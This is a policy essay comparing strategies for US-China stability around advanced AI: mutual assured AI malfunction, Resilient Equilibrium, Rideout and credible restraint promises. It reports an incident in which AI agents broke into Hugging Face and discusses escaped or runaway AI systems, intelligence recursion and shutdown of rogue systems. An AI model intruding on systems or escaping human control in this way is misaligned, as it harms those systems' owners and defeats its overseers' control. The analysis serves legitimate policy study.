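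Habit explains that neglect better. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, observe that security leaders seldom choose their priorities. The attacks of September 11, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned a president's plans. Officials could see many of the underlying trends in advance but mostly failed to plan for the worst outcomes. If AI policy works this way, officials will prepare for the kind of accident that has already happened, and limits on development will seem unrealistic until a disaster makes them seem obvious. The incident channel fits this pattern well. RAND's participants asked for something like it in spring 2025, and the two governments agreed on one more than a year later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

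Officials might also be discussing limits in private. Sullivan's negotiators worked on the nuclear statement for over a year before the public heard of it, and the tests under the June executive order are classified. If serious talks about limits were under way, an agreement could appear with little warning. But such talks would need people who can count chips and evaluate models, and neither government has brought those people together with anyone who could make a deal. Sullivan and McGuire, now out of office, are also free to recommend limits, and neither does so for now. Officials quite likely have an occasional private conversation about limits, but they are unlikely to be negotiating in secret.

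Officials most likely avoid the subject out of both judgement and habit. They have good reasons to reject an agreement they couldn't check, and over time those reasons have made them reluctant to ask whether they could check a more modest one. VOA quotes Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, who calls a conversation about risks the "low-hanging fruit" of talks with China. But Sullivan, who spent a year getting Beijing to agree to one sentence, writes that there is no low-hanging fruit there.

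The Super Intelligence Force should finish its work in early 2027. If it recommends testing ways to verify a limit on development, even a limit that nobody is yet willing to accept, that would suggest officials have taken the question seriously. If it deals only with incidents, it will have prepared the United States for another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, but not for an agreement to limit development.

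## Can rivals keep the peace without limiting development?

Two governments that reject a cap on AI still need a way to avoid fighting over it. Security analysts have proposed several approaches that don't require the two to agree on limits to what they build. Some rely mainly on threats, others on stronger defences or on promises. All are meant to restrain governments, so they may do little about an AI system that no government controls.

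### Threatening to wreck a bid for dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could attack the other and survive. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its AI projects, perhaps by quietly spoiling training runs. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also mentions cyberattacks on data centres and strikes on the power supply.

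MAIM is partly a prediction of how states will behave. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that spies and military hackers already prepare to disrupt rivals' technology as part of their job. Frontier AI is also easy to disrupt because its data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, its developers have lax security, and its chips come from fragile supply chains. A state that fixed all these weaknesses would fall behind in the race.

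The rest of MAIM is advice on making the threat less dangerous. Rivals should discuss what they would consider intolerable, try mild sabotage before anything worse, and avoid protecting their own projects in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

The clearest "red line" that Hendrycks and Khoja propose is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They think this is the most likely way for a state to get far ahead of its rivals, and also a likely way to lose control of AI. The training run in Memphis could therefore go ahead, but if the company then had a huge number of copies of the new model design its successor without people, China would have grounds to disrupt the work. MAIM doesn't need a treaty, but if it succeeds, it still limits AI development, because states hold back out of fear rather than by agreement.

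Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would succeed. They cite the large number of targets, poor intelligence and the lack of a clear threshold. They also worry that each government would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* says that a government could miss a breakthrough that lets its rival dominate, or mistake normal work for a threat and sabotage it.

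Rehman and his co-authors also argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A state that stops developing AI gives up its programme, which is about all it would lose if a rival sabotaged the work. It may as well continue and hope to finish before the attack, especially if finishing would let it block the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja sensibly propose tying the threat to especially risky methods. A state that avoided those methods could keep the rest of its programme, so it would have something to lose. A state that raced regardless would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. The proposal works only if the rivals agree on which methods are safe enough to leave alone.

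They are less convincing about the threshold, though they point out that vague threats can deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. But a blackout is obvious, while a company could hand its research over to AI gradually, and an outsider would struggle to tell when people had stopped directing it.

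A rival also needs time to respond. David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft treaty, thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks, which would be too fast. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. They also suggest using transparency measures to enforce earlier red lines if necessary. However, an earlier line would forbid more ordinary research and give both sides more occasions for sabotage.

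Some critics doubt that governments would feel threatened enough to attack. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the idea that a rival's superintelligence would invite a disarming strike as an example of hype. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller adds that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to copy it and use it better. China would then rather spy on AI facilities in places like Memphis than sabotage them, because sabotage would destroy what it wanted to copy.

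Hendrycks and Khoja object that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They are right about poor intelligence and fear of a breakthrough, which would exist without the doctrine. But a government that announces a policy of sabotage makes sabotage more normal, and each side would have to wonder whether every failed training run was an attack.

### Preparing for many small shocks

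Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, offers an alternative he calls "Resilient Equilibrium" in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. MAIM is designed for a sudden leap, but Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and in some fields long before others. A brilliant AI might improve software quickly, but a new drug would still need trials and a new weapon would still need a factory. If so, no country would have a single moment when it could subdue the rest.

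Mazarr worries more about a growing series of separate emergencies. A terrorist might use AI to design a pathogen, or an AI system might cause serious harm by itself. Few would come from a rival government, and bombing its data centres would not prevent them. The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the kind of event he worries about.

His strategy has four parts:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and cooperate against dangers such as AI-designed bioweapons.
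- The United States learns as much as it can about AI progress abroad, and improves its ability to detect accidents and trace attacks.
- It keeps investing in AI so that it doesn't fall decisively behind.
- It makes its AI industry and the rest of society harder to cripple.

Mazarr emphasises resilience above all. AI developers would spread out their facilities, hide some and protect others. The government would strengthen cybersecurity, train the public and prepare essential services to run with damaged systems. The country would also keep enough capacity to retaliate that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. Mazarr thinks this is closer than MAIM to what kept the peace in the Cold War, when each superpower could strike back after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works differently. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and hope it will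 hold for some years until governments can replace it with a more verifiable system.

Mazarr's strategy depends heavily on AI advancing gradually. He admits that a single dramatic threshold, or even a widespread belief in one, could tempt governments to attack. The acceleration Amodei describes makes that belief more likely. Still, most of Mazarr's measures would be useful however fast AI develops. For example, hospitals that can operate during a cyberattack are valuable whether the attacker is China, a criminal or a runaway AI agent.

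The promise not to attack is weaker, because a government gives up nothing by making it and could quickly break it out of fear. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, and treats them as a starting point for other measures.

### Being able to come second

Frelinger and Mueller's "Rideout" strategy also relies on resilience, but it depends less on how AI progress unfolds. They want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options open as possible for its later leaders. They would strengthen the AI industry against attack and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

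The strategy becomes much more plausible if Fearon is right that a nuclear power can keep its deterrent after a rival builds AGI. Washington could then accept coming second for a while, provided that its missile submarines, communications and factories could withstand whatever the new AI produced. Beijing could make the same preparations, and neither would have to attack in desperation.

According to RAND, a country that loses the race to advanced AI could later pull ahead with only modestly better resilience and risk management. The leader may suffer the worst accidents, and a country that recovers quickly can keep using AI while others repair the damage. But this holds only if the accidents are survivable and the winner doesn't use its lead to cripple the loser first.

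Rideout also has a timing problem. A defender can counter new weapons only after learning roughly what they are, and a sudden jump in AI ability could produce many at once. Some countermeasures would also alarm the rival. For instance, a system that protects American satellites by disabling Chinese ones would look to Chinese officials much like preparation for an attack.

### Promising not to use the power

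Patell and Guest want the United States to promise its rivals that it won't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they compare ways to make that promise believable. The promise wouldn't limit AI development.

In a simple model, an aggressive American government would gain 100 from dominating the world and lose 30 from a preventive war. Breaking a public promise would bring a penalty, such as anger at home and a ruined reputation. If the penalty is 30, the government still gains 70 by breaking its promise. The promise is reliable only if the penalty is at least 100.

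Paying something in advance to show good faith works even less well. A peaceful government would pay up to 30 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 130 because it also expects to collect the 100 later. So an aggressive government would gladly make any payment that a peaceful one would.

These examples assume that the rival is certain the United States will gain the power to dominate. Suppose instead that Beijing sees a 50% chance that such power is possible, a 50% chance that America would then get it, and a 50% chance that America would use it. The chance of all three is 12.5%. If subjugation would be ten times as bad for China as a preventive war, Beijing should attack whenever the chance of subjugation is above 10%. Reducing Beijing's estimate that America would use its power from 50% to 35% would bring the combined chance to just under 9%, which is low enough to keep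 the peace.

But reassurance gets harder as AI improves. If Beijing became 90% sure that dominance was possible and 90% sure that America would achieve it, Washington would have to get Beijing's remaining estimate down to about 12%. Patell and Guest's strategy is therefore most practical early on, when governments have the least reason to think they need it.

Some proposals would fit within existing American institutions. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. The president could appoint military leaders with a record of caution. Congress could require the government to consult it before a first strike, although the wording would need care. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that lasted more than a week and involved members of the armed forces, so it would not cover an AI-enabled attack that took an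 hour and involved no soldiers.

Congress could also end, at least for weapons developed with AI, an exemption that lets the Pentagon describe its most secret weapons programmes to only a handful of legislators. Patell and Guest warn that this could backfire by suggesting that the United States expects to have alarming new weapons soon.

If these measures weren't enough, they suggest more radical ones:

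- **Chips held abroad.** American companies could keep many of their chips in another country and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.
- **Weapons that can only defend.** A weapon could be built to fire only after an enemy attack, or to disable itself on entering a rival's airspace.
- **Automatic penalties.** A device could cut the power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a milder version, in which UN sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to prevent it.

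Each of these measures has an obvious weakness. A country strong enough to dominate the world might also be strong enough to take back its chips, although it would have to attack the host and the rival at almost the same time. Defensive weapons reassure nobody if the rest of the arsenal can still be used to attack. Both sides would have reason to fool the sensors, and a false alarm could trigger the automatic penalty. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such measures today, and they aren't sure it should.

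The milder measures would probably help a little. Mueller notes that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments notice whatever confirms their suspicions. Talk of an "eternal 1991" from the head of a leading AI company could easily affect their views more than a new paragraph in a model's instructions.

### Where the strategies conflict

Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack on a country's AI into three approaches. "Protect and preempt" makes an attack likely to fail, or first destroys the attacker's means of carrying it out. "Threaten and respond" makes the consequences too severe for an attack to be worthwhile. "Reassure and reward" makes peace look better than attacking. The four strategies combine these approaches differently and would affect a site like the one in Memphis in very different ways.

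| Strategy | Main approach | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Threaten | Visible and exposed to sabotage |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Protect, with some reassurance | Dispersed, hardened and sometimes hidden |
| Rideout | Protect | Harder to put out of action |
| Demonstrating restraint | Reassure | Possibly moved in part to other countries |

MAIM fits awkwardly with Mueller's approaches because it threatens the kind of attack they are meant to prevent. It also offers some reassurance, since a state that leaves its projects exposed can't easily make a secret bid for dominance. But a country can't both leave its data centres exposed to reassure a rival and protect them from that rival. Mueller adds that the American AI industry would be hard to make vulnerable on purpose because it has many sites and several private owners.

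Threatening retaliation also makes it harder to reassure a rival, because retaliation requires effective offensive weapons, which frighten the other side. The threat of retaliation may not even deter a state that is losing the race. Such a state might accept losing its own AI industry if it could destroy the leader's larger one. To prevent that, the leader would have to threaten something worse, but such a threat is hard to believe as a response to a small act of sabotage.

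A country defending itself is at a disadvantage because it pays for most of its protection in advance, while an attacker can look for whatever weak point remains. Making each attack unlikely to succeed is also not enough if the attacker spends and risks little by trying. A missile strike is expensive and dangerous, but a hacker can fail a hundred times and try again.

In Resilient Equilibrium, Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing parts of its own. These aims conflict because if China also concealed parts of its AI, each government would know less about the other, and the fear of a hidden breakthrough would grow. Spreading out facilities without hiding them would avoid some of this problem.

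A few measures fit all four strategies. Better ways to trace an attack would discourage secret sabotage and reduce the risk of punishing the wrong country. Backups for power, communications and medical services threaten nobody. Mueller also recommends talks with China about shared risks. The planned incident channel could help both governments tell an accident from an attack.

### An AI that no government controls

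In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs both peace between states and a way for people to live alongside AI while keeping meaningful control of their affairs. Peace between states is not enough because an escaped AI system might not fear retaliation and would not be bound by a treaty. They argue that the two needs depend on each other, because rivals on the edge of war are unlikely to build the institutions that such control requires.

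MAIM can help prevent loss of control. If Beijing disrupted a project in which AI was designing its own successors, it might prevent a disaster that would have harmed China too. But a rival would have to see the danger in time, and the system would have to be in a project the rival could reach. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not part of a bid for world dominance, so under MAIM, no state would have had a reason to stop them beforehand.

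MAIM could also make an AI's escape harder to recognise. Participants in RAND's exercise about rogue agents couldn't tell at first whether to blame China or an AI. If both governments regularly sabotaged each other's AI, they would be quicker to blame each other for damage that a runaway system had caused.

Mazarr's strategy is better suited to accidents that a country can survive. He lists loss of control among the threats, and his resilience programme covers research on aligning and controlling AI as well as recovery from attacks. These preparations might have limited the harm from the Hugging Face incident, but they would be much less reliable against a system that understood the defences better than the defenders did.

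Rideout would help with recovery too, but the extra data centres and backup power that keep AI running after a Chinese attack could also keep a rogue system running. Governments would need a dependable way to shut down their own AI, including the backups, and they would have to keep rivals from triggering the shutdown.

The promises Patell and Guest propose assume that a government controls its AI and can choose not to misuse it. Some of the research they call for would still help, since a model that reliably respects sovereignty must first reliably follow instructions. But the most ambitious version of their proposal could make matters worse. To guarantee that later models also respect sovereignty, developers might have to build models that refuse to help create successors without the same rule. Patell and Guest point out that this would probably suppress developers' ability to change a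 model's goals, an ability many researchers think is necessary to correct dangerous mistakes.

None of the four strategies therefore replaces a limit on development for someone who mainly fears losing control of superintelligence. MAIM comes closest because it might stop development.

### A route to limits, or a reason to avoid them?

Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements. They think wary rivals would never accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop violations, and that governments won't hurry to build inspection systems without a strong reason. Fear of sabotage could be that reason. A state might rather admit inspectors to its data centre than suffer a cyberattack from a rival that had misjudged what was happening there.

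A ban on recursion that both sides accepted and verified through inspections would be a restraint agreement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares MAIM with a 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, for a moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Both assume that outsiders can notice dangerous progress and interrupt it before anyone builds superintelligence. The main difference is that Yudkowsky would start with an agreement, while Hendrycks and Khoja would start with threats and hope for an agreement later.

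The threats could also prevent that agreement, because a rival could use an inspector's list of data centres to choose targets. MAIM would lead towards inspections only if governments feared a rival's mistaken attack more than they feared helping that rival find targets.

Resilience has a mixed effect on the incentive to race, as the RAND model illustrates. In the earlier example, AGI was worth 100 to the winner and 20 to the loser, and haste did damage worth 30. A state had to be 80% sure its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If Rideout made coming second worth 60, the gain from racing would halve and the required confidence would fall to 40%. But resilience should also reduce the damage from haste, and if that fell from 30 to 15, the required confidence would return to 80%.

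Whether Rideout makes restraint easier therefore depends on what it protects against. Measures that make a rival's victory tolerable help an agreement, but those that limit the harm from accidents and wars reduce the need for one. Officials could reasonably want both, since fewer people would die if no agreement were reached. But a government that felt safe enough might never reconsider limits. The concealed and dispersed facilities that Mazarr describes would also make a later cap much harder to verify.

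Patell and Guest's approach would also weaken a rival's motive to seek a cap. A credible promise would ease the rival's fear of domination, one of its main reasons to want a cap, but not its fear of accidents. However, the stronger versions of the promise require evidence that the United States has no secret AI it could use to break its word, which would mean tracking large amounts of American computing power. If the two governments built such a system to check each other's promises, they could also use much of it to check a cap on training.
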